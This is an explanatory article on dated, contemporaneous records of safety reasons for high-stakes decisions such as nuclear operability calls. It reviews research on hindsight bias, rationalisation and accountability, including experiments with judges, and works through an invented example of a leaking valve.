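# Written safety reasons recorded at the time of high-stakes decisions

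## What a record of safety reasons is and what it is meant to prevent

A contemporaneous record of safety reasons is a dated account of a decision and the reasons for it, which the decision-makers finalise before anyone knows the outcome. Nuclear operators write such records when they keep a reactor running with a damaged part. Space agencies write them before a launch, and AI developers may write them before a release decision, the decision to make a model available inside the company or to the public. The core of the record is the safety rationale, the stated reasons for judging the step safe enough to take. People who ask for these records usually want to prevent post-hoc rationalisation, which means justifying a choice afterwards with reasons that did not motivate it. Some also hope that writing the reasons down will improve the decision. Evidence that records achieve one of these aims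 is weak evidence that they achieve the other.

The word "contemporaneous" has a fairly strict meaning in laboratories and drug factories. The FDA, the US regulator of food and drugs, asks staff to sign and date each entry while they perform the task. *ALCOA-C*, Ohio State University's guide to research documentation, also requires anyone who changes an entry to leave the original visible and to date, sign and explain the change. These rules suit a temperature reading, which someone takes at a single moment. Reasons are harder to date, because a manager may lean one way for hours before deciding. Much of what follows depends on when in those hours the manager writes the reasons down.

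### Neighbouring documents

An event log records what happened and when, and its entries can be very short. In an operability decision, a nuclear plant judges that degraded equipment can still do its safety job, so the plant may keep running. *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tells inspectors that a plant may record its first screening of a fault as a log entry or a ticked box, and may or may not have written down its basis. If it has not, the inspector has to ask, and the plant explains its basis only after the decision. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors likewise read shift logs to find faults that deserve a determination, and examine the justification separately.

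A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the argument to be "compelling", and ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, uses the term for all of the documentation. A safety case therefore covers a whole system and is meant to persuade, whereas a decision record covers one choice on one day, including the reasons against it. The decision-maker may well cite the safety case as evidence.

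Minutes come closer, but they leave out any reason that nobody said aloud, and a committee often approves them at its next meeting, when the outcome may already be known. Accident investigators write after the outcome and usually know far more than the decider did, so their reports are a better guide to the accident than to what the decider was thinking.

### Three things that go by one name

"Post-hoc rationalisation" covers at least three different things, and a dated record does not bear on them equally.

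Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalization as ordinary reasoning run backwards. Someone acts, then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often goes on to hold them. In one experiment he reviews, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. Gamblers also rate a horse's chances higher once they have bet on it. A manager who has just approved three more weeks of operation is in much the same position as the gambler.

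Once people learn the outcome of a decision, they also tend to believe they had expected it. This tendency, called hindsight bias, does not require a motive to misremember. An engineer who put the chance of failure at one in ten may sincerely recall, after a failure, having thought it likely.

People also shape accounts for outsiders. Cushman places this behavior in a separate family of theories, in which people at risk of blame profess good motives or innocence even at the expense of the truth. He allows that they may sincerely believe what they profess, since people who have convinced themselves are better at convincing others.

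A dated record guards against shifted memory because anyone can compare what the engineer recalls with what the engineer wrote. It guards against accounts shaped for outsiders in the same way, provided the outsiders can get hold of it. Judges, too, are often wary of reasons that an agency offers only after someone sues. But an author who expects outsiders to read the record may shape it for them from the start. Reasons fitted to a choice already made are harder to prevent, because a manager who decides at ten and writes at eleven can still record a rationalisation.

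Cushman himself argues that rationalisation is often useful. Instincts, habits and social norms carry information that people have never put into words, and inventing a reason for a habitual act can produce a true belief. In his example, a Fijian mother avoids certain fish because custom forbids them and concludes, correctly, that they are dangerous. An experienced operator's unease about a noise may work the same way. But the argument depends on experience having trained the habit well, and experience is poor training for rare accidents, because a habit of keeping the plant running is rewarded on every day without one.

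Any record of reasons is also limited to those its author could state and was willing to defend, which may not be the ones that led to the decision. Cushman reviews a large body of research suggesting that people often cannot observe the causes of their own actions, and that when they name a cause correctly they have usually inferred it. Such a record may still be enough for a regulator, since an inspector can test a stated reason against the evidence whatever caused the decision.

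### When to write

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people to write down their thoughts on four political questions, including the death penalty, either before or after marking their positions. Some expected to justify their views to a stranger whose opinions they did not know. Coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for how much they recognized competing considerations and connected them. Among people who expected to justify their views to the stranger, the average score was 2.05 for those who wrote first and 1.39 for those who marked their positions first. Among people who did not expect to justify their views to anyone, the order made hardly any difference (1.56 and 1.64).

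People's thinking narrowed when they had committed to a choice and also expected a reader, but not when they had only committed. The result is called bolstering, which means collecting arguments for a choice one is already committed to. This is a concern for safety records, because the people who write them nearly always expect a reader. However, the scores measure how complex the thoughts were, and complex thoughts do not guarantee a correct choice.

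Pre-decisional accountability means knowing, before deciding, that one will have to justify the choice. In a Government Executive (2017) interview, Tetlock said it helps judgement only if people respect the audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

Safety reasons need to be recorded well before the choice, because people's assessments can shift toward one side before they decide. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, gave 50 students an evenly balanced libel case and told them to hold off deciding because another judge was about to rule on a similar one. The students had already rated the same kinds of argument in isolation, before they knew of the case. When they rated them again, still without giving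 a verdict, their assessments had shifted to fit one side. Only three of the 50 later gave a verdict against their preliminary leaning. The shift also appeared when people were told only to memorise or understand the case. In an earlier experiment that Simon and colleagues describe, people who had decided found it hard to recall their earlier assessments, so they could not easily have reconstructed them for a written record.

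Writing reasons down before a decision helps prevent people from fitting them to a choice already made, but it works much less well when people already want a particular outcome. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020), a published reply to Cushman, points out that people struggling with an urge often adopt a convenient belief first and then act on it. A manager who badly wants to avoid a shutdown can record reasons before deciding and still produce a rationalisation.

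Someone could write down the reasons at any of four moments: before the choice, at the choice, after the choice while the outcome is still open, or after the outcome. Real procedures can involve more than one. The NRC's *GL 91-18 Assistance Navigator Guidance* describes an older arrangement in which a plant made an immediate determination and then a "prompt" one, whose purpose was "to support the immediate determination". That wording comes close to an instruction to bolster the first determination. A complete rewrite of the chapter removed both terms, according to the NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019). Under the rewritten chapter, a plant may decide based on limited information, but should collect whatever could change the conclusion and promptly decide based on the complete set.

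### Four claims made for such records

Supporters tend to run several benefits together. They are worth listing apart, because each depends on something different:

- Better decisions. Writing helps the decider to notice something in time to act on it, so it has to come before the choice.
- Accurate memory. Any record will serve if its author fixes it before the outcome, though a late one preserves a late state of mind.
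- Accountability. Outsiders can hold the decider to the written reasons. They need access, and they need to know that nobody has quietly changed the text.
- Learning. People compare what they expected with what happened, which works only if they wrote expectations definite enough to be wrong, and probably only over many decisions.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a review chapter on intelligence analysis that calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before anyone prescribes more of it. The same caution seems right for the other claims.

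### A leaking valve, written up four times

In an invented example, an operator at a nuclear plant finds a valve leaking 0.3 litres a minute in a backup cooling line at 06:40 on a Monday. In an accident, the backup tank must supply water for eight hours. It holds 960 litres more than that requires, so the plant could tolerate a leak of 2 litres a minute. But the operator measured the leak at low pressure, while the line was idle. The next planned shutdown is 19 days away, and the plant manager has until noon to decide what to do.

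Before the choice, the manager might write:

> Monday, 07:30. We can shut down and repair now, run until the planned shutdown, or spend four hours testing the line at full pressure and then choose. The leak is 0.3 l/min at low pressure, and the limit is 2 l/min. We do not know the rate at full pressure, but the duty engineer expects it to be several times higher. I have no firm view yet. If the test shows more than 1 l/min, I will shut down.

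At the choice:

> Monday, 11:50. We will keep running until the planned shutdown. The leak is 0.3 l/min and the limit is 2 l/min. I assume it will not grow much under pressure, because a valve of this type on our other unit behaved well last year. The duty engineer disagrees and wants a full-pressure test. I think the test would strain the valve for little gain. Crews will measure the leak every shift, and we will shut down if it exceeds 1 l/min.

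After the choice, when an inspector has asked for the basis and the valve is still holding:

> Wednesday, 15:00. The valve can still do its job. The leak is small, steady and less than a sixth of the limit. The supplier confirms that valves of this type tolerate such leaks, and we have found the same on our other unit.

After the outcome there are two versions. If the valve holds until the shutdown:

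> The leak was minor, and we correctly judged that it would stay so.

If the line starts up on the eleventh day and the leak jumps to 5 litres a minute:

> We accepted a known and temporary risk on the information we had. Nobody could have foreseen so sudden an increase.

Only the 07:30 entry could have changed the decision, because it lists the four-hour test while there is still time to run it that morning. In the 11:50 entry, the manager treats the test as a complaint to answer. Readers can't tell whether the manager had been concerned about straining the valve all along or thought of it at 11:45. Each line of Wednesday's entry is accurate, but the entry is misleading because it includes a supplier's letter that arrived on Tuesday, too late to affect the decision, and leaves out the engineer's objection. The Monday and Wednesday entries would read the same whether the valve later held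 or failed, but the manager can write the last entry only after finding out which happened.

### What a useful record contains

The parts of the record worth insisting on are mostly those that people leave out when they write it later. They leave out the options first. Unless the record lists what else the manager could have done, a reader sees an argument for running and cannot tell whether anyone considered the test. They leave out uncertainty next. "We do not know the rate at full pressure" becomes an assumption by noon and is missing by Wednesday. Assumptions therefore need to be listed separately, each with the reason for it, so that a colleague can challenge the weak one (here, that one valve's good performance predicts another's).

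The evidence needs dates, because without them readers will count the supplier's letter among the grounds for a decision made before it arrived. The NRC asks plants to assess a fault on "what is known at the time", and a reader can apply that standard fairly only with a list of what the plant knew that day. Recorded dissent includes both the objection and the reply. The reply matters as much as the objection because it commits the manager to a reason that can turn out to be wrong. Conditions for reversal, such as the threshold of 1 litre a minute, commit the manager to a number chosen before there was a bad reading to explain away. The name and time show who made the judgement and at which of the four moments they wrote it down.

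Existing guidance covers part of this. The NRC's list of possible elements for an operability determination includes the affected equipment, its safety function, the effect of the fault, the basis for the conclusion and any compensating measures. The list does not include rejected options or dissent. The conclusion itself can express little doubt, because the NRC recognises no state between operable and inoperable. The NRC's general rule for reversal is that the plant should declare the equipment inoperable if information emerges that negates the earlier determination. The manager's threshold is stricter because it specifies in advance what would count as such information. When the supplier's letter arrives on Tuesday, the manager can add it as a second, dated entry and leave Monday's reasons unchanged.

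## Laboratory experiments on memory, hindsight and having to justify a choice

One of the first experiments on hindsight bias compared people's written forecasts with their later memories of them. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to forecast the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. For each trip, the students gave probabilities from 0 to 100% for fifteen possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they thought had happened.

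A total of 116 students took both parts. Among those whose memories erred more in one direction than the other, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, but this difference is only borderline evidence that the bias grows with time. For events students thought had not happened, 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

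Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line to the typical (median) remembered probability for each original one:

- if the student thought the event had happened: remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original
- if the student thought it had not: remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original

A student who had originally said 30% would therefore tend to remember about 65% in the first case and 26% in the second. These values are rough because some of the medians are based on five or fewer answers, but the two lines are far apart.

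Writing the forecast did not seem to protect anyone's memory of it. The researchers also asked 64 students who had missed the first session what they would have forecast before the trips. Their answers leaned much the same way when measured against the other students' median forecasts. This comparison is cruder than checking a person's memory against that person's own forecast, but it suggests that an engineer who writes down a one-in-ten chance of failure and never rereads it may misremember about as readily as one who wrote nothing. The benefit comes from later checking memory against the written record, a comparison that preregistration also relies on by having scientists file their predictions before collecting data.

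The students later reported that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened, so most of these surprises disappeared in memory. Fischhoff and Beyth speculated that this could interfere with learning. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for 50% events, and then be surprised again by the next 30% event. They did not test whether the distortion made later forecasts worse. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still describes a seemingly surprise-free past leading to a surprise-filled future as something that could happen "in the extreme".

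### What an outcome does to the evidence

Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem to have mattered. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes three experiments on this. In the first, students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. The others also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as true, and for most of them the report was false.

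Students who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who were also told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21.3% among students who read only the passage and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with 80 to 100 students. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who were not told, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

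The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage from 1 to 7. In one group, students told of a British victory gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a rating of 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 from those told nothing. An accident investigator is in a similar position to the students who were told an outcome. The warning signs in a log will look more important than they did when someone wrote them down, and the investigator cannot easily tell how much more unless the decision-maker also recorded which facts seemed important at the time.

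Asking people to disregard the outcome helped very little. In the second experiment, 80 students answered as they would have "had they not known the outcome", but still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not been told what happened, and the guessers who knew an outcome were off by 8.7 points. A regulator who asks whether a judgement made at a plant was reasonable at the time has the same task as those 94 students. A mistake can be unfair to the person under review. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review article, connects this kind of second-guessing with blame, as when a manager gets a poor annual evaluation because of a single hiring decision.

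It is sensible to revise a judgment somewhat after learning the outcome. Fischhoff points out that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars should raise the odds of a Gurkha victory after seeing them win a fifth. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß and colleagues (2023) in which people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned the true values of other, related objects. The same people's estimates of new objects improved. If part of the bias is a by-product of learning, those who learn most from an accident may remember least accurately what they believed before it. A dated record preserves the old belief without interfering with learning.

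Direct repetitions of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average bias of 0.60 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the original replicates poorly. Both studies also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may belong to one line of work and be weaker evidence than two independent failures. A meta-analysis of the much larger literature on the bias, by Guilbault and colleagues (2004), found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. The bias is probably real but smaller than the early experiments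 suggest.

### Giving reasons for the other possibilities

Writing reasons can reduce hindsight bias even after the outcome is known, depending on which outcomes the reasons support. Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned that one diagnosis was correct and stated the probabilities they would have given beforehand. Some participants in each group also had to list a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who knew the answer, the ones who listed reasons showed hindsight bias less often.

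This result is more useful here than those of most student experiments because the neuropsychologists were professionals judging a case in their own field. Those who gave reasons had to argue for all three diagnoses, including the ones that had turned out wrong, whereas plant staff explaining why a valve was safe normally argue for that conclusion only. A form with a single box for "basis" therefore does not prompt the kind of reasons that Arkes and colleagues tested. However, they compared giving reasons for all three diagnoses with giving none, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from considering the alternatives and how much from thinking for longer.

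### Sincere reasons that did no work

A dated record can accurately preserve a reason that had no part in the decision. In a review, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers asked.

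Choice blindness is the failure to notice that one is explaining a choice one did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest, they explained the choice as if it were their own, and a few praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The same group (2012) later had 160 people fill in a survey on moral questions, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Of these participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many went on to argue for it.

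These experiments are easy to over-apply. Someone glancing at two strangers' faces has little at stake and may have only a weak preference, and some participants may have noticed the swap but felt awkward saying so. An engineer who has spent a week arguing about a seal would surely notice if the file recorded the opposite view. The survey experiment is closer to record-keeping because people defended written text that they assumed was their own. If a colleague tidies up a manager's reasons before an inspector arrives, the manager may sincerely defend the tidied version. It is therefore important to protect the original text from unrecorded edits, even when everyone is honest.

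### Why the same demand can improve thinking or harden a position

Since 1970, psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how people make judgments they expect to have to justify to a reader or listener. The most common finding is that people take longer to decide. Whether they use the extra time well depends largely on what they know about that audience and whether they have already committed to a position.

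Tetlock and colleagues assume that people want to satisfy their audience with as little effort as possible. When people know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to do this is to agree. In the experiment with 325 people, some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to nobody. Among those who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, the average position on a seven-point scale (higher is more liberal) was about 5.5 when they expected a liberal audience, 4.4 when they expected a conservative one and 4.8 when they expected none.

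People who wrote before marking their positions still conformed in this way, and the writing may have encouraged it, because people who marked their positions first did not shift significantly. Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected the shift to be automatic, concluded that writing had given people the chance to think their way into the other person's point of view. A manager drafting reasons for a director known to want the plant running could persuade himself of the director's view as he writes. In the Government Executive interview, Tetlock described some of these changes as "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. A record written during such a shift would misrepresent the writer's own view even though it was written on time.

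Having to give reasons can improve a decision when people have not yet chosen and do not know what their audience thinks. They cannot simply agree with the audience, so they have to work out what a critic would say, and they can still act on a good objection. The duty engineer's worry about full pressure, raised at 07:30, gives the manager a reason to run the test.

Once the manager has announced that the plant will keep running, accepting the same worry means admitting a mistake to whoever reads the file, so effort that might have gone into finding objections goes into answering them. The manager may work just as hard on the record, and it may even become longer. In the 1989 experiment, where most participants were liberal, people who committed themselves before writing down their thoughts wrote more liberal thoughts on each issue than people who wrote first (2.16 against 1.72). The number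 of conservative thoughts hardly differed (0.67 against 0.77). Bolstering mostly added supporting thoughts and removed few opposing ones, so a long list of supporting reasons is poor evidence of careful thought.

People who expected no reader also wrote more liberal thoughts if they had committed first (2.26 against 1.75), although their complexity scores did not fall. Private commitment may slightly shift the balance of reasons people give without making their thinking less complex. This complicates the claim that commitment does harm only when people expect a reader.

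Job insecurity can make the hardening worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers could put more resources into a policy that was already failing. They were most likely to do so when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A regulator who demands a fuller justification of a doubtful decision from a frightened manager may make the manager more committed to it.

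### The conditions under which it helps

Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review of the experiments lists more conditions than Tetlock gave in his interview. Besides not knowing the audience's views, people should learn that they are accountable before they form any opinion. The audience should care about accuracy, and more about how people reached their judgement than about the result. It should also be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

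People may need to be told that they will have to give reasons before they see the evidence, not just before they decide. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, describes an experiment by Tetlock on a murder trial. According to the summary, being accountable made people rely less on their first theory of the case when they weighed the evidence, but only if they knew they would be accountable before they saw the evidence. People who learned of it afterwards had presumably already interpreted the evidence in light of a first impression. In the valve example, a manager who is told at 11:00 that an inspector will want reasons still has an hour before the noon decision, but has already been interpreting readings for four hours.

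Telling people that a decision is important does not have the same effect as telling them that they will have to justify it. Tetlock and colleagues note that raising the importance of a task has increased overconfidence in some experiments, whereas accountability reduced it. Managers at a nuclear plant already know that safety is important, so a form that opens by reminding them may add nothing useful.

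Researchers have usually favoured judging people on their process, because people who answer only for results can become anxious and keep investing in a failing course of action. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) qualifies that advice. In its three studies, people estimated a value from several cues. Those who had to justify their process consistently judged better than those who answered for the outcome in simple tasks, where each cue contributes separately to the value. They had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the cues have to be read in combination.

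The likely reason is that having to justify a process strengthens step-by-step analysis, while people often handle complicated patterns by comparing them with cases they remember. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) wrote that it was still unclear why judgements based on remembered cases do not benefit. This is a problem for safety records because some dangerous faults are combinations of smaller ones. A manager who considers a slow leak and a slightly weak pump separately may accept each, and a written argument that does the same could be wrong even if it is clear and honest.

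A manager may also have to satisfy several readers who want different things. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied people in this position and distinguished low-effort responses, such as passing the decision to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation, from working hard on a complex compromise. A plant manager whose file will go to both the owner and the regulator can respond in either way, and the easy responses can look responsible on paper. For example, "Referred to engineering for further evaluation" may describe a real inquiry or a way to avoid the decision.

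### From a taped conversation to a licence

The accountable participants in the 1989 experiment expected to explain their opinions to another participant while a tape recorder ran. They felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but also reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15). A manager would probably not report the same after writing a justification that could lose the plant its licence. The participants did not risk their jobs, and their notes were not going to be used in court.

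It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people search harder for objections or leave out doubts that might look bad later. People taped discussing the death penalty in an experiment have little reason to leave out such doubts. Most of these experiments also took place in a single sitting, and none had people justify dozens of decisions about minor faults. They therefore don't show whether the early benefits last once writing justifications becomes routine, or whether people get better at writing for the reader without getting better at deciding.

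Workplaces also combine conditions that experimenters usually vary one at a time. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a review written for the National Academies, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note that an intelligence analyst's audience may be of equal or higher status, have known or unknown views, and be collaborative or adversarial. A plant manager's readers are likely to include several of these types at once. Their views will rarely be unknown, since most managers have a good idea of what the owner wants.

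*Do the Right Thing* reports a test of accountability on people in their own line of work. Account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability had considerably different effects on them than on people in laboratory studies. It could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. Advertising staff are used to pleasing clients and may be an extreme case. But they knew their audience well, as most managers do, and that is the condition under which the laboratory experiments also found people shifting towards the reader's views.

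## Experiments with judges, officials and auditors who must write reasons

American judges have a phrase, "it won't write", for a ruling that seems right until they try to explain it on paper. If this happens often, writing reasons before a decision should improve the decision as well as preserve the reasons. Liu tested this idea in three studies of serving judges in China (*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, 2018). Judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were less influenced by an irrelevant reason to dislike the defendant. A forced pause had a similar effect, while delegating the writing made the bias stronger.

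Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), reported an earlier version of the first two studies. In it, 145 judges on training courses in Zhejiang province read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. She chased their motorcycle and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges decided whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter, and then chose a sentence. About half also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. The bribe had no bearing on the killing, so any extra punishment for it was bias.

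Liu randomly assigned the judges to three procedures. Some went straight to the verdict. Others first wrote down what might justify each of the two possible verdicts. The rest had to spend at least a minute on a page that told them to reread the case and think. The average sentences, in years, were:

| Procedure | Told of the bribe | Not told | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the verdict | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
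| Wrote reasons for both verdicts first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited at least a minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The gap shrank by about a year under both slower procedures, but each average comes from only 20 to 27 judges. Liu estimated the reduction from writing at 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to two years. The estimate for waiting was even less certain. Liu reported the effect of writing as significant in the 2018 article but as only marginally significant in the dissertation.

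The judges did not seem to expect the bias. When Liu asked how often their feelings about the people in a case influenced their decisions, 73% answered never or only in extreme circumstances. Asking decision-makers whether they need such a safeguard is therefore unlikely to be informative.

### Whether the writing or the delay did the work

Writing may have helped mainly by slowing the judges down, since waiting reduced the gap about as much. Judges who went straight to the verdict took 206 seconds on average, compared with 284 for those who had to wait and 322 for those who wrote. Both slower groups were also less confident in their decisions (66% and 64%, against 72%), which Liu takes as a sign that they had begun to question their first reaction.

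Another of Liu's experiments also suggests that writing about the case is not essential. Some judges had to answer a difficult question about a legal definition before deciding a case to which the definition was irrelevant. Their decisions moved in the direction Liu had predicted, although the result was of borderline statistical significance. Liu also describes an experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) in which car experts relied less on a misleading starting price after talking about reasons against it.

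But the groups were too small to show that waiting and writing work equally well. Among judges who went straight to the verdict, the conviction rate was 15 percentage points higher for those told of the bribe. The gap was almost the same, at 14 points, among judges who waited first, but among those who wrote first, the rate was 3 points lower for those told of the bribe. None of these differences is statistically reliable, but writing may have reduced the influence of the bribe information more than waiting did.

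If the benefit came from the delay, the result is less useful for a nuclear plant. Liu's judges decided a case in a few minutes on a laptop or tablet during a class, but the manager with the leaking valve has until noon, so one more minute of thought would probably change little. Writing leaves a record, which a pause does not, and it could still help by making the manager argue for shutting down as well as for running, as Liu's judges had to argue for both verdicts.

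A follow-up experiment shows why the wording of the request might matter. The judges sentenced a thief, and some of them learned that he had recently been in prison for another theft. The law required them to take this into account, and they added about a year under all three procedures, so writing did not seem to make them discount a legally relevant fact. However, the judges who wrote first in this experiment only had to explain why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. They were slightly more confident than those who decided directly (76% against 70%), whereas arguing for both verdicts in the robbery case had made judges less confident. Liu attributes this to the lack of conflict between feeling and law in the theft case, but the one-sided request may also have encouraged bolstering.

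A larger Swedish experiment found much less benefit, even though the reasons had to cover both sides. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2017), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, sent a questionnaire to professional judges and to lay judges, members of the public who sit alongside them. The judges read about a witness to an assault who had recently served a prison sentence for weapons offences, and assessed how much this damaged his credibility. Some first had to write down why his record might matter and why it might not.

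Among the professional judges, 21% of those who wrote reasons thought the conviction counted against the witness, compared with 24% of those who did not. Among the lay judges, the figures were 38% and 37%. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reduced the professionals' reliance on the conviction, which they call weak evidence at best.

Three-quarters of the professional judges already ignored the conviction, so there was little bias to remove. Fewer professionals completed the version that asked for reasons (96, against 143 for the other version), and the researchers excluded anyone who left the reasons blank. Those who remained may already have been more careful or less busy, so even the small difference among professionals could have another cause.

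### Reasons before or after the verdict

The largest effect in Liu's dissertation came from changing the order in which judges gave their verdict and reasons. In the case they decided, a poor man taking his wife to hospital to give birth hit another man with his motorcycle. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the driver could easily pay. Liu treats full compensation as what the law required, though sympathy for the driver would incline a judge to award less.

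Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 ordered full compensation (65%). Of the 44 who gave their verdict first, 14 did so (32%). The average award was 183,490 yuan in the first group and 138,402 yuan in the second. This is a large difference for such a small change in procedure, and the judges were making a decision they might face at work. The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues had shown an effect of order only on the complexity of people's thoughts.

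The judges who gave their verdict first were also more confident in it (69% against 56%). Liu suggests that they convinced themselves while explaining a decision they had already made. If so, a manager who writes down the reasons for a decision two days after making it may become surer of it without learning anything new. However, no group gave a verdict without writing reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether late reasons are worse than none. The judges who gave their verdict first were asked for reasons on a separate page afterward, so they may not have known when they decided that they would have to explain themselves.

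It is debatable whether the stricter rulings were better. In another of Liu's cases, a businessman kidnapped with his nephew killed an innocent person to save them both. Judges who read the arguments in more formal legal language convicted him less often (19 of 43, against 27 of 39). Liu counts this as the more deliberate response, though many people would disagree. Less emotional decisions are not always safer, especially if writing suppresses emotions such as an engineer's unease about a noise.

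Katz and Zamir (2025) point out in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that earlier experiments had examined how giving reasons affects biases, but not how it affects people's willingness to depart from a formal rule when following it seems unfair. Their four preregistered experiments examine that willingness, and whether one court's departure from a rule affects rulings in later cases where the rule causes no such difficulty. Precedent matters in plants for a similar reason, since a well-argued exception for one valve could be reused for the next.

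In most of these experiments, judges wrote for researchers and had no need to worry about how anyone would use what they wrote. In Liu's experiment, however, some judges learned that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously, but this had no detectable effect on their rulings. The experiment had only about 50 judges, and the audience could not identify them, so it is weak evidence about the effects of writing for a regulator.

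### When someone else does the writing

Many people who sign a statement of reasons did not draft it. Judges often leave the drafting to law clerks, and the manager might reasonably ask a licensing engineer to write up the decision on the valve. Liu designed the third study in the 2018 article to resemble delegation to a clerk, and found that delegating reinforced the judges' biases.

One plausible explanation is that a judge who delegates the writing of reasons receives a fluent defence of the decision without having to look for its weak points. A manager who drafts the justification may notice that nobody has measured the leak at full pressure. A licensing engineer who has been told the conclusion may notice this too, but is less free to act on it. Delegation might do less harm if the engineer set out the case for each option before the manager chose.

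*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024), a study of courts in Shenzhen, describes how judges first reach a decision, then have an AI system generate reasoning to support it, and finally revise that reasoning into the judgment. Liu and Li argue that this process could amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so delegating the writing may not always have this effect.

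### Sound reasons for biased rulings

Written reasons do not reliably reveal bias. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that factors the law excludes could sway Chinese judges, then examined how those judges justified the results. The judges interpreted legal standards to suit their conclusion, adjusted which law applied, and asserted or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it. They also drew different conclusions from the same facts.

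These techniques are hard to detect because they are all ordinary parts of legal reasoning. Engineering has close equivalents. A manager who wants to keep operating can interpret "able to do its safety job" generously, decide that a stricter procedure covers some other kind of fault, or argue that a leak at low pressure reveals little about a leak at high pressure. A careful engineer could also honestly hold any of these views. An inspector who reads one record at a time will struggle to tell the difference, though a manager who always interprets the standard in favour of operating would be easier to spot across many records.

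This is consistent with Liu's finding that writing first reduced bias. Writing may weaken an improper influence, but the text may still not show whatever influence remains. Liu describes an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016) in which judges convicted an unsympathetic defendant more often than a sympathetic one. Their reasons, written after the verdict, did not mention the defendant's character.

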